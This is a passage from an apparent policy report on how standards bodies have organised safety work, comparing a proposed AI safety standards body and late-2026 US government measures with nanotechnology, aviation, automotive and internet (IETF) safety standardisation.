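The threshold would probably cause the most trouble. In a hypothetical example, two companies use the same 100-step cyberattack test. One adds strict safeguards when a model completes 50 steps, the other when it completes 80. If both develop a model that completes 65, the first company restricts it and the second releases it normally, though each has followed its own framework. A common threshold of 50 would impose new costs on the second company, while a threshold of 80 would let the first relax its safeguards. This conflict has the same form as the war of attrition between two test methods.

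Adopting ISO's procedure would not resolve it, because ISO 31000 also defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives. The same approach made ISO's AI management standard unsuitable for the EU's AI Act. SAFA could borrow the cycle of assessment and review, but it would have to add limits based on harm to other people.

### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, almost five months after Hassabis's proposal, SAFA is not known to have launched or named a chief executive. The September timetable still allows for a start in early 2027. SAFA has published no standards, so its pace cannot be compared with that of the NIST consortium, which had a government deadline and existing staff.

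The government returned to the subject on 29 September, five days after The Information's report, when the White House announced an executive order and a voluntary accord with the industry, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House task force began work in October and told AI companies to report incidents. The task force then gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

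According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Meta and Nvidia are taking part even though their chief executives had opposed the earlier plan. The arrangement overlaps with two of SAFA's intended functions, incident reporting and auditing. Unless SAFA launches within weeks, companies will have to choose their auditors before it can certify any.

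Congress could expand or reduce SAFA's role. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Two of them, the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, rely on independent organisations to verify safety, and SAFA could help set those organisations' methods and qualifications. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies and require the companies to meet government standards, although most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

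## Nanotechnology: a safety working group set up at the start

TC260 and SC 42 each worked on AI for years before creating a dedicated safety group. ISO's nanotechnology committee, TC 229, had one from its first meeting in November 2005. That group, Working Group 3 (WG 3), covers health, safety and environment. Because it replaced no earlier arrangement, its pace is best compared with that of TC 229's other working groups.

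Nanotechnology uses materials with structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in size. A familiar substance can behave differently at that scale, which makes the material useful but also means that tests on larger particles may not show how it affects the body.

### Why safety had its own group

BSI, the British standards body, proposed an ISO committee on nanotechnologies in early 2005. The proposal listed "risk and environmental issues" among the committee's tasks, alongside terminology and measurement, according to *Nano ISO standards* (2005), a copy of the American notice on the blog NanoBot. ISO approved the committee in June, with a British chair and secretariat. Times Higher Education's *Inaugural Meeting of ISO Technical Committee on Nanotechnologies* (2005) reports that the British government supported the first meeting. Delegates at that meeting set up three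 working groups, with Canada leading terminology, Japan leading measurement and the United States leading safety (WG 3).

In *Developing standards for nanotechnologies* (2006), the chair, Peter Hatto, listed the gaps they had to fill: there were no internationally agreed terms, no agreed protocols for testing whether nanoparticles are toxic, and no standard way to evaluate their effect on the environment. Murashov and Howard, who both worked at NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, attribute the early work on safety standards to concern about possible risks and the need to manage them early (*The US must help set international standards for nanotechnology*, 2008). In *Update on ISO nanotechnology standards activities*, Ensor, an American delegate, gives a more commercial reason for the committee as a whole, putting research spending in 2004 at more than $4 billion and expecting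 trade to need standards. The two accounts are compatible, since an industry that hoped to sell nanomaterials had good reason to study the hazards before an accident.

Hatto's 2006 slides also covered the recall of "Magic Nano", a German bathroom spray. At least 77 people had reported breathing problems after using it, and six went to hospital. But the recall came more than four months after the London meeting, so it cannot have prompted the creation of WG 3.

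The dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops fits the timing better. European consumers turned against GM food in the late 1990s, and in November 2004 a campaign website published GM Watch's *New report after GM food here comes nano food* (2004). But neither the notice of BSI's proposal nor Hatto's 2006 presentation mentions GM crops, so the dispute's influence is plausible but undocumented.

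Overload, one of the five possible reasons for a separate group, does not apply because there was no earlier group to relieve. The committee's scope also names no law or deadline. A wish to reassure the public is easier to see in two task groups that the chair requested in 2008, one on sustainability and the other on consumers and society, than in WG 3. Delemarle and Throne-Holst, who sat on the French and Norwegian committees that follow TC 229, interpret the task groups in *The Role of Standardisation in the Shaping of a Vision for Nanotechnology* (2012) as attempts to show the technology's benefits and make its products acceptable. Task groups cannot propose new projects, whereas WG 3 writes documents.

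### What each country wanted

National interests influenced who led each group. According to Delemarle and Throne-Holst, Canada took the terminology group partly out of national interest and partly to spread the leadership posts across continents. Japan's electronics industry used carbon nanotubes, and the Japanese-led measurement group worked almost entirely on them. China wanted international recognition for its own material specifications, and in 2008 it obtained a fourth group for them. Delemarle and Throne-Holst mistakenly name Britain as the leader of WG 3, so they do not explain why the United States took it.

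A 2008 dispute shows what the United States had at stake. BSI asked TC 229 to turn a British guide on handling nanomaterials into an international standard. The guide sorted materials into four hazard categories and gave each a workplace exposure benchmark. For fibres, the benchmark was a tenth of the American limit for asbestos. For insoluble particles, it was one-fifteenth of the limit for the same material in larger particles, or 20,000 particles per cubic centimetre of air.

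Murashov and Howard objected that these figures were based on an assumption that smaller particles are more dangerous, not on a full risk assessment. They warned that an ISO standard of this kind could lead to restrictions on making and using nanomaterials, as earlier standards had for asbestos. The scientific objection was reasonable, but it also suited a country that was spending about $1.5 billion a year on nanotechnology. A specification on the same subject appeared in 2012, about four years after the proposal.

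Murashov, who had led WG 3's first project, became the group's convenor in 2014 by unanimous choice, according to ANSI's *US Leadership of International Nanotechnology Standards* (2014). He comes from a research institute and has no product to defend, so he is closer to Farrell and Simcoe's neutral chair than a company employee would be. He may still share his country's view of how much caution is justified.

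### The first documents

TC 229's first approved project was a vocabulary for nanoparticles, based on a British document, and its second was WG 3's report on workplace safety. Both were under way by December 2006. The vocabulary appeared in August 2008 and the report in October, according to ISO's *Nanotechnologies. Health and safety practices in occupational settings relevant to nanotechnologies* (2008). The vocabulary took at least 20 months and the safety report at least 22. WG 3 was no faster, even though it was writing a technical report, which needs less agreement than a specification such as the vocabulary.

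The groups differed more in the kinds of document they wrote. The table counts the projects that *Standardization in support of safe and successful nanotechnologies* (Hatto, 2008) listed that October, including the two finished ones. It omits a WG 3 guide on safe handling because the list does not give its type.

| Group | Technical reports | Technical specifications | Full standards |
|---|---|---|---|
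| Terminology | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Measurement | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| WG 3, safety | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Material specifications | 0 | 3 | 0 |

WG 3 had three of the four full standards, and all three had already reached the enquiry stage. ISO published them in 2010. WG 3 had the most uncertain subject of any group, but these standards cover narrow laboratory methods and don't set a safe level of exposure. One covers how to detect endotoxin, a bacterial contaminant that could make a harmless nanomaterial look toxic. Another describes how to produce airborne metal nanoparticles for inhalation tests, and the third describes how to measure the particles in the test chamber.

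Employers received mostly guidance rather than full standards. When ISO (2009) announced the workplace report, Hatto presented it as useful knowledge while safety standards were still being developed. Genorma's *ISO/TR 12885:2018* (2018) shows that its replacement, ten years later, was another technical report. iTeh's partial catalogue, *ISO/TC 229/WG 3*, lists eight reports, eight specifications and only four full standards. One of the specifications, from 2014, describes "control banding", which helps employers choose protective measures even when they know little about a material's toxicity.

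TC 229 also started projects more easily than it finished them. Delemarle and Throne-Holst found that countries voted for projects even when they had no experts to contribute, partly so that others would return the favour. One delegate recalled a "fear of the white page" in the early years. When Delemarle and Throne-Holst counted, the committee had 33 projects but had published only two documents.

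The work is still slow despite the committee's experience. Denis Koltsov, the committee's current chair, says in the workshop report *Toward an international standardisation roadmap for nanomedicine* that a test method takes two to four years after approval. Part of that time is spent checking that different laboratories get the same result.

### Waiting for definitions and measurements

WG 3's 2008 plan put terminology first, then measurement, then toxicity tests, because toxicity tests depend on measurement. In an inhalation test, for example, animals breathe air containing nanoparticles, and researchers look for damage. ISO 10808, the 2010 standard for the test chamber, requires the laboratory to measure the particles' mass, size distribution, number and composition.

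Mass alone is not enough. If all the particles are spheres of diameter *d* and density *ρ*, a mass *m* of them per unit of air contains this many:

*N* = 6*m*/(π*ρd*³)

Suppose two laboratories each test silver particles at 100 micrograms per cubic metre of air. The first uses particles 100 nanometres in diameter and has about 18,000 per cubic centimetre. The second uses 20-nanometre particles and has 125 times as many, or about 2.3 million, with five times the total surface area. If the harm depends on surface area, the second laboratory may find damage where the first finds none, and two reports that gave only the mass would seem to contradict each other. If silver counted as insoluble under the British guide, the first laboratory's air would be just below the benchmark of 20,000 particles per cubic centimetre, and the second's would be more than 100 times above it.

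The workplace report took its definition of the nanoscale from the vocabulary, which was published two months earlier. Other terms took longer to define. A participant from the Foresight Nanotech Institute, an American organisation that promotes the technology, called the process "glacial" because after three years there was still no agreed definition of nanotechnology.

However, WG 3's three laboratory standards reached the enquiry stage while the core terms were still in draft, because a test on metal particles can specify exactly which particles it uses. Measurement was sometimes a greater obstacle than definitions. In late 2009, delegates concluded that the measurement group had to look beyond carbon nanotubes to support the other groups' work. WG 3 therefore depended partly on priorities that Japan had set for its own reasons.

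Separating terminology from safety also affected the definition. *Democratic Experiments* (Laurent 2017), which is based partly on observation of the committee, describes how the terminology group settled on a range of "approximately" 1 to 100 nanometres. The lower limit excluded ordinary molecules, but "approximately" allowed for fullerenes, ball-shaped carbon molecules that are slightly smaller than 1 nanometre but too important to the field to leave out.

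Some researchers preferred to define nanomaterials by properties that affect toxicity, such as how readily they release ions. The group rejected this approach because laboratories had no standard way to measure such properties, and choosing an instrument would have favoured its owner. Members also considered linking the definition to risk "political". A definition by size was easier to agree on, but it did not separate dangerous materials from harmless ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency concluded in 2006 that size alone could not define a new regulatory category, and it then assessed substances case by case.

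### Participants and regulators

Government laboratories and agencies supplied most of the regular participants. Delemarle and Throne-Holst identified 72 delegates who attended all three of the committee's meetings between May 2008 and June 2009. Of these, 44 came from government bodies, 24 from companies, three from universities and one from elsewhere. These figures cover all of TC 229, so WG 3's membership may have differed. A committee with few company delegates can still represent economic interests, because governments also promote their national industries.

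*Civil society organisations participating in ISO TC 228 and ISO TC 229* (Hauert, Audétat and colleagues) describes a Swiss project in which the University of Lausanne helped consumer, environmental and labour groups comment on draft nanotechnology and tourism standards. The organisers received more than 900 emails about the two committees in two years. With a toxicologist's help, the groups changed a table on when suppliers must provide a safety data sheet for a nanomaterial. But TC 229, the nanotechnology committee, rejected comments on how to deal with uncertainty, and general remarks failed unless they came with replacement wording. The groups gained access fairly easily, but influencing the standards took technical knowledge and many hours of work.

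Regulators were interested in the committee's work but less committed to using its results. Under the EU's 2009 cosmetics law, the definition of nanomaterials was to be adapted if an international one emerged, but by late 2010 the European Commission was consulting on its own definition. The Commission had also requested standards for measuring nanomaterials and people's exposure to them (Hatto, 2011, *Standardization for nanotechnologies in support of the market, regulators and the public*).

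Governments could also work through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that maintains widely used chemical safety tests. In 2013 it concluded that existing chemical tests were generally suitable for nanomaterials, with adjustments where necessary, according to *Nanoparticles in Construction Materials and Other Applications, and Implications of Nanoparticle Use*. This reduced the need for entirely new tests from ISO, although WG 3's methods for preparing and measuring samples could still help laboratories adapt the existing ones. Clear examples of regulators making a WG 3 document binding are hard to find.

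### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like AI systems today, nanomaterials were already on sale when WG 3 began to study their hazards. In both fields, experts also have to agree on what they are regulating while companies argue over how broad the definition should be. Critics of China's standard for AI agents, for example, complained that its central term was unclear.

TC 229's experience suggests that an AI safety group will produce little beyond guidance if it must get its terms and measurements from groups with different priorities. MLCommons avoided this problem by handling hazard definitions, prompts and scoring rules in one group, though its benchmark has no formal authority.

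The comparison with AI is weaker on measurement. Laboratories can count and weigh silver particles, even if different instruments give somewhat different answers. A chatbot's tendency to help with a crime has no equivalent unit, and the result depends on how hard the tester tries, as PRISM Eval's study for MLCommons showed.

Nanomaterials also change more slowly than AI models. A silver particle of a given size and coating will have the same properties at the end of a four-year project as at the start, and the first workplace report remained in use for ten years. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a test designed around one model's weaknesses could be obsolete before the enquiry vote. Rules on how to choose test questions, check the judges and report the margin of error would last longer, and are the closest AI equivalent to WG 3's laboratory standards.

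## Aircraft and road vehicles: software safety committees, old and new

Unlike nanotechnology, which had no earlier safety group to compare with WG 3, aviation and the car industry had committees writing software safety standards long before machine learning arrived. Both industries later set up separate groups for machine learning, and aviation's new group has already taken longer than its old one did.

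### DO-178C and the regulators behind it

RTCA, an American non-profit aviation standards body, published DO-178, its guidance on aircraft software, in 1982 and revised it in 1985 and 1992. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, publishes the same text as ED-12. For the third revision, DO-178C, the two bodies formed a joint committee, with one chair from the engine maker Pratt & Whitney and one from Airbus. The committee first met in March 2005, and RTCA approved the text in December 2011, six years and nine months later. The 1992 revision had taken about three years.

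This was slow for a committee whose terms of reference required it to change the core text as little as possible. Most of the new material went into four separate documents, on software tools, model-based design, object-oriented programming and formal methods. One likely reason for the caution is that manufacturers had built their procedures around the old text, so even a small change in wording could add to the cost of the next aircraft.

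DO-178C divides software into five levels according to the worst effect a failure could have. Level A is for software whose failure could cause a crash, and Level E is for software that does not affect safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A, 62 at Level C and 26 at Level D. They must trace the code to written requirements and test it as thoroughly as its level requires.

At Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program should sound a warning if an aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. Three tests are enough to show this. The warning should sound when the aircraft is low with its gear up, but not when it is low with its gear down or high with its gear up. If the programmer forgot to check the gear, the warning will wrongly sound in the second test.

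DO-178C has force because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it as a way to show that software meets their rules, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. A manufacturer may propose another method but must convince the regulator that it is as good. The FAA recognised DO-178C in July 2013, 19 months after RTCA approved it, so companies waited 100 months in all for a text they could fully rely on.

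Acceptance can come sooner. EASA proposed to accept EUROCAE's guidance on the endurance of hybrid-electric engines about ten months after publication, according to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

### A joint group for machine learning

EUROCAE created Working Group 114 (WG-114) in June 2019. On 19 June, during the Paris Air Show, SAE International (2019), an engineering association, announced its own committee, G-34. The two groups work as one on a single text, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983.

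EUROCAE's *New working group* notice gave the group a mandate to prepare standards and guides for developing and certifying aviation systems that use AI. It cited no law or request from a regulator. EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and the FAA began formal work around 2022, so the industry seems to have anticipated the regulators' demand. EUROCAE's *Annual Report May 2018* had already called AI a "strategic area". It also reported a faster procedure for launching working groups, though this does not help them finish their work sooner once they have started.

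Regulators joined early. By February 2021 the group had more than 500 engineers and researchers, including some from the FAA, EASA and the Canadian and Brazilian authorities, according to SAE International (2021). Employees of Airbus and Thales now chair the EUROCAE side. Both companies will have to follow the standard, so neither chair is neutral in Farrell and Simcoe's sense.

The group's first task was a report on where existing standards fall short, which was due within six months but took 22. SAE issued the report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, on 30 April 2021. The group concluded that established methods alone could not provide enough confidence in machine learning.

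A neural network trained to give the landing gear warning, for example, contains no written decision about altitude or gear that an engineer could trace to a requirement. Coverage tests also lose their meaning, because every neuron takes part to some degree in every calculation. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage.

A second report, which classifies AI techniques, followed in December 2024. Meanwhile, the main text went through many drafts. In December 2023, about 40 members met in Brazil to discuss draft 5B, and more than 100 others joined online. SAE Update (2024) reported "excellent progress" in resolving "conflicting views".

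The target date for publication then moved repeatedly:

- In mid-2025, an earlier version of EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave the end of 2025.
- In August 2025, the group's own slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026.
- EUROCAE's annual report for 2025 gave the third quarter of 2026.
- The current version of EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives 31 December 2026.

In early December 2026 the text was still a draft, and the group was due to meet on 7 December. The report of worked examples, meant to show companies how to apply the standard, has slipped by a year, to mid-2027.

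Some of the delay comes from having two parent bodies. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. While the group was still answering them, EUROCAE opened a separate consultation in August and also received extensive comments. SAE then planned a second ballot for March 2026.

### What the regulators disagree about

The FAA and EASA both want a common standard, but they want different things from it. The FAA objects that the draft puts too much weight on how developers build a model and too little on how the finished model performs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it expects companies to set requirements for six characteristics of a trained model and prove that the installed system meets them. The characteristics include the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the conditions in which it will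 fly.

The difference affects what a company has to do. A developer could curate its data carefully, document every training run and still end up with a model that reacts badly to a slightly noisy sensor, which a purely process-based standard might miss. But good test results are weak evidence if the developer chose the test data badly. A sensible standard therefore needs both kinds of evidence, and the disagreement is over how much weight to give each.

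EASA worries mainly about time, because the EU's AI Act requires it to write rules on AI in aviation and it wants those rules to refer to the standard. It also insists that the standard cover air traffic management as well as aircraft. Covering both makes the standard more useful in Europe but harder to write, since the two fields use different scales of assurance.

The group has also failed to agree on guidance for Levels A and B, the most safety-critical software, so the first edition stops at Level C. It covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change after installation, and leaves human factors and information security to separate reports. A second edition is to add other techniques, such as reinforcement learning. Narrowing the scope was probably the quickest way to get a first edition out, but it postpones the hardest questions.

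None of the published schedules gives a reason for the delays, so the link to these disputes is an inference. The number of comments is a more direct cause, though many of them may concern the same disputes.

Regulators have acted without waiting for ED-324 to be published. The FAA and Collins Aerospace agreed on a way to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. They chose a Level D function because the pilot makes the final decision. EASA (2026) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and new draft guidance the following June. The November proposal refers to the draft of ED-324, so the draft has begun to influence regulation. *EASA Takes New Path To Certifying Safety-Critical AI For Aviation* (Warwick) attributes the difficulty of aligning the FAA and EASA to their very different ways of making rules, a difference that a standards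 group can't remove.

SAE has also changed the document's code. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) called it AS6983, with "AS" indicating a standard, but the code now begins with "ARP", which indicates a recommended practice. The change matters less than it might seem, because regulators already accept another SAE recommended practice, on the development of aircraft systems.

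### ISO 26262 and a shorter route for AI in cars

The main standard for functional safety in cars is ISO 26262. It is adapted from IEC 61508, the general standard on which JWG 4's work is also based. An ISO working group started work on it in late 2005, and ISO published most of it about six years later, in November 2011. The second edition, in December 2018, extended it to trucks, buses and motorcycles. ISO 26262 did not need a regulator's acceptance to become important, because carmakers commonly require it in contracts with suppliers.

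ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. But a camera system can miss a pedestrian in low sun without any fault. ISO 21448 covers such hazards under what the industry calls "safety of the intended functionality". In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) endorse a review's conclusion that neither standard deals adequately with the particular problems of AI.

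ISO's road vehicle committee, TC 22, assigned AI safety to a new group, WG 14, instead of the group that maintains ISO 26262. Simon Burton, a safety researcher who had worked at Bosch and the Fraunhofer research organisation, led WG 14. Work was under way by 2022, and ISO published the result, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024.

A publicly available specification (PAS) saves time because it needs only one ballot within the committee, instead of an enquiry vote and a final vote, and because the threshold for approval is lower. If 30 members vote, a PAS can pass with 14 votes against it, whereas eight would defeat a full standard. The lower threshold probably saves more time than the shorter voting, because the group does not have to satisfy every substantial minority.

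ISO 21448 appeared as a PAS in January 2019 and as a full standard in June 2022, so publishing the PAS first gave companies a usable text almost three and a half years earlier. But a PAS expires after six years at most, so TC 22 must replace or convert PAS 8800 by December 2030.

On 10 February 2026, only 14 months after ISO/PAS 8800 was published, ISO registered proposals for PAS 8800-1, on definitions and concepts, and PAS 8800-2, on general requirements. ISO (2026) gives no reason for the division, but the titles suggest that it lets the group revise the requirements as the technology changes without reopening the definitions, which should change rarely. The word "general" also leaves room for later parts on particular uses of AI. JWG 4 divided TS 22440 in a similar way. Both parts were again proposed as PAS documents, which suggests that TC 22 did not yet consider the subject settled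 enough for a full standard.

### UL 4600: one draft and a balanced panel

UL, an American organisation that tests products and writes safety standards, instead began its work on self-driving vehicles with a complete draft from one company, Edge Case Research. The main author was the company's co-founder Philip Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. UL's panel first met in June 2019, the same month that the aviation group on machine learning began. UL published the standard, UL 4600, about ten months later, in April 2020. By 2023 it was in its third edition, and the aviation group had drawn on it for ED-324.

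A company that sells safety services stands to gain from a standard that requires a lot of safety work. The main protection against this conflict of interest was the voting panel, which included vehicle developers, suppliers, insurers, academics and government bodies. American National Standards Institute (ANSI) rules normally prevent any single interest category from holding more than a third of the seats on a panel for a safety standard.

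UL also requires approval from two-thirds of those voting. On a panel of 30, a category could have at most ten members. If everyone votes, it takes 20 votes to approve a text and 11 to block it, so no category can do either alone. The limit on category size also makes it hard to pack a meeting, as the steel conduit makers did in *Allied Tube*. But members in different categories can still have similar interests, for example if an academic consults for a carmaker.

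The content of UL 4600 also helped. The standard calls for developers to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It lists many hazards and mistakes to consider but sets no maximum crash rate or minimum driving-test score. The panel could therefore agree on what developers should consider without agreeing on how safe a vehicle must be. This makes the standard flexible, but two companies can follow it and reach different levels of safety.

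### What explains the difference in pace

| Document | Period | Time taken | Regulator waiting? | Starting text | Lower threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | March 2005 – December 2011 | 6¾ years | Yes, two | Previous edition | No |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | June 2019 – | Almost 7½ years, unpublished | Yes, two | None | No |
| ISO 26262, first edition | Late 2005 – November 2011 | About 6 years | No | IEC 61508 as a model | No |
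| ISO/PAS 8800 | By 2022 – December 2024 | At least 2 years | No | Related standards and TR 5469 | Yes |
| UL 4600 | June 2019 – April 2020 | About 10 months | No | Complete draft | No |

The starting points differ somewhat. UL 4600's ten months exclude the time Koopman's company spent on the draft. ED-324's time includes work on the first report, and it would be about five and a half years if counted from that report's publication.

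All five documents had a dedicated group, so having one cannot explain the differences. The aviation groups were not quick, even though regulators were waiting for their work. In China, by contrast, the Cyberspace Administration settled several disputed points about human-like AI services in its own rules. One regulator with a clear preference can end an argument, but two with different preferences add their own disagreement to the companies'. In aviation, both regulators have to accept the result for it to be worth much, because aircraft makers sell worldwide and want to certify each system once.

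There is more evidence that starting from a ready draft speeds up standard-setting. UL 4600 took about as long as ETSI's AI security standard, which began as a finished British code. But DO-178C also started from a complete text and took almost seven years, so a draft seems to help most when companies have not yet invested in an older version. People who have already certified products have more reason to argue over each change.

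The lower approval threshold probably helped PAS 8800, though it also had ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and JWG 4's predecessor report to build on. UL 4600 was also faster, even though its panel needed two-thirds approval, so a high threshold need not slow the work. Nobody had to accept either document as proof of legal compliance. But regulators use aviation's texts to decide whether an aircraft may fly, so they and the companies have good reason to examine every sentence.

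### Overlapping groups

Ullrich and colleagues counted 102 standards in development that relate to AI safety in automated vehicles. About a quarter came from SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI. Another 17% came from ISO's committee on intelligent transport systems and 10% from the software engineering subcommittee. IEEE had 21 projects across five committees. The part of TC 22 that handles both functional safety and AI had only seven.

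The total overstates the duplication. It includes a test track for sudden lane changes and updates to general criteria for evaluating computer security, which hardly compete with PAS 8800. Many of the others cover separate driving functions, such as motorway driving or parking.

Still, the groups' core work overlaps. In 2024, a company developing a self-driving car could expect safety guidance from PAS 8800, another TC 22 group's specification on automated driving, JWG 4's requirements and UL 4600. SC 42 was also writing standards on data quality and robustness that affect the same neural networks. Each document may define its terms differently, and the company has to show how its work satisfies every document its customers ask for. The groups also draw on a limited number of specialists who understand both safety engineering and machine learning.

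Some of this repetition is useful. PAS 8800 could draw on TR 5469 and adapt it to cars, which is less work than starting again. Ullrich and colleagues found that the general AI standards paid more attention than the automotive ones to data and to a system's whole life cycle. They advise engineers to use both for now, and argue that driving-specific standards are worth having if the committees align them with the general ones.

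Aviation standards bodies limit duplication by writing standards jointly. EUROCAE develops 55% of its work with RTCA and 17% with SAE, so a manufacturer normally finds the same requirements under a European and an American document number. However, joint work means more people must agree on each text, as the two rounds of comments on ED-324 show. The car industry has more documents to reconcile, but a delay in one group does not necessarily hold up the others.

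Joint work has not removed all overlap in aviation either. In 2023 EUROCAE set up another group, WG-127, to write simpler software guidance for small aircraft and drones, partly because new companies found DO-178C hard to interpret. WG-127 also intends to cover AI in lower-risk uses, and the first edition of ED-324 is limited to Level C and below. The two groups will have to agree on which text the maker of a small drone should follow.

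## Internet standards: a security review of every document instead of one committee

In aviation and the car industry, specialist committees write safety documents for other engineers to follow. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has specialist groups too, but it also requires every document it publishes to discuss security, so the designers of an email protocol, for example, cannot leave the subject to another committee. Security experts review each document before it is approved.

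The IETF sorts its working groups into areas, each run by area directors. The security area has 30 working groups, according to the IETF, and they write protocols for purposes such as encryption and proving identity. In mid-2026, the IETF's *Security Area (sec)* page listed Christopher Inacio and Deb Cooley as its directors. The directors of all areas sit on the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves documents that the IETF then publishes as Requests for Comments (RFCs), a series that includes standards and informational texts.

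### From an empty sentence to a required analysis

*Thou Shalt Discuss Security* (Whitaker, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) traces the security section to a 1990 RFC, where it read in full, "Security issues are not discussed in this memo." Over 90% of new RFCs had a security section by the time *Instructions to RFC Authors* (Postel, 1993) made it compulsory. Postel's one-sentence rule did not explain what authors should write. In his own security section, he wrote that the document raised no security issues and referred readers to Section 6, although the rule is in Section 8.

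In March 1997, 24 people met at a workshop of the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's overall design. They wanted to keep the 1990 sentence out of future RFCs. *Report of the IAB Security Architecture Workshop* (Bellovin, 1998) gives the rising rate of attacks as a reason for concern and mentions no regulator. Participants also noted that protocol designers often lacked the time, interest or training for security work, and that the IETF could not order volunteers from the security area to do it for them. The workshop recommended that authors list the threats to their protocol and explain how they had dealt with each.

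Fuller guidance followed in July 2003, when the IETF published RFC 3552. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, start from a threat model, a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do. Authors should assume that an attacker can read, change, delete or forge any message on the network, but has not taken over the computers at either end. They must then:

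- consider eavesdropping, replay, the insertion, deletion and modification of messages, and attacks in which someone secretly sits between the two parties;
- identify ways to make the service unavailable;
- state which attacks the protocol resists, which it does not, and which are out of scope and why.

A replay attack shows why authors need such a list. Someone who records an encrypted order to buy shares can send it again without being able to read it, and the purchase may happen twice. Encryption alone does not prevent this, so authors have to specify which protections they expect from an encrypted connection, rather than just write that their protocol runs over one.

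As an example, Rescorla and Korver also reworked the security section of SMTP, the internet's email protocol. The original standard had no such section. A later revision had one of 1,256 words, in which Whitaker and colleagues found keywords for only one of ten security topics. The reworked section has 2,638 words and covers six. It warns that an eavesdropper can read messages and that forging a sender is trivial.

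### From draft to approval

A standard now passes through these steps:

1. The working group writes the draft, including the security section. Its chair can request an early security review.
2. When the group has finished, the IETF invites comments from everyone in a "last call". The security directorate, a pool of about 50 reviewers, assigns one of them to the draft.
3. The reviewer grades the draft on a scale from "Ready" to "Not ready" and sends comments to the authors and the IESG.
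4. The IESG votes. A director who finds a serious problem can enter a "Discuss" position, which holds the draft.

A negative review does not block a draft by itself. According to the IETF, the reviews are meant mainly to show the security directors which drafts need their attention, and secondarily to improve the text.

Under the ballot rules that the IESG (2025) published in May, a standard needs at least one "Yes", the support or acceptance of two-thirds of the directors, and no outstanding "Discuss". If 14 directors take part, ten must support or accept the draft, but any one director can hold it with a "Discuss". A security director therefore has more power than any single objector in ISO, where nobody has a veto.

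The IESG can override a lone "Discuss" at a second meeting if no other director has supported it in writing. The second security director can prevent this by supporting the first. If the IESG then deadlocks, its chair can call a final vote, in which a draft passes with two-thirds in favour and no more than two against. The two security directors can therefore delay a draft together, but they can't reject it without a third director.

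RFC 3552 itself changed during IESG review. Bill Fenner, a director from outside the security area, had concerns about the draft, and Rescorla and Korver posted a new version on 11 February 2003. The next day Fenner wrote that it resolved his concerns, according to the document history in IETF's *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (2003). The IESG approved the text on 13 February, according to IESG's *Protocol Action* (2003). That was two days after the new version was posted, but Rescorla and Korver had also needed time to write it, and publication took another five months.

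A security director can use the same power to make authors fill gaps in their analysis. The IETF lists problems that security reviewers find repeatedly. One is an instruction to "use TLS", the standard way of encrypting web traffic, without explaining how a program should check who is at the other end. Another is the claim that a document introduces no new security considerations, which the IETF calls "rarely true".

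### Mass surveillance as an attack

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how extensively governments were monitoring internet traffic. That November, the IETF decided at its Vancouver meeting that such monitoring was an attack on users, according to The Register's *IETF plans to NSA-proof all future internet protocols* (2014). *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), published as RFC 7258, recorded the decision six months later. Farrell here is the computer scientist Stephen Farrell, not the economist Joseph Farrell.

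RFC 7258 uses "attack" in a technical sense, for behaviour that defeats the intentions of the people communicating without their agreement. The motive is irrelevant, because a protocol cannot block a criminal while allowing a police force to use the same technique. Authors must be able to explain, if asked, whether mass surveillance matters to their protocol and how they have considered it. For example, a messaging protocol may encrypt every message and still reveal who is talking to whom.

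RFC 7258 applied to every working group and did not require another section in each document. A separate privacy group would have had to write its own standard and then persuade the others to use it. But RFC 7258 contains no test that a protocol must pass, so its effect depends on reviewers asking how a protocol's designers considered pervasive monitoring and judging the answer. It also leaves room for disagreement about how much monitoring to allow, since network operators need some to manage traffic and block spam.

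### Time and workload

In *Evaluation of a Sample of RFC Produced in 2018*, Huitema (2020) found that the average RFC took three years and four months, including two years and ten months in the working group. The last call and IESG review took three to four months, and editing and publication took about as long. According to the RFC Editor, the review stage includes the work of several directorates besides the security directorate. Together, these late reviews took no more than about a tenth of the total time on average.

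That figure leaves out the time that working groups spend on security before the last call. No known study has measured how much time the security reviews add by themselves, and Simcoe's study of delay in the IETF looked at commercial conflict instead.

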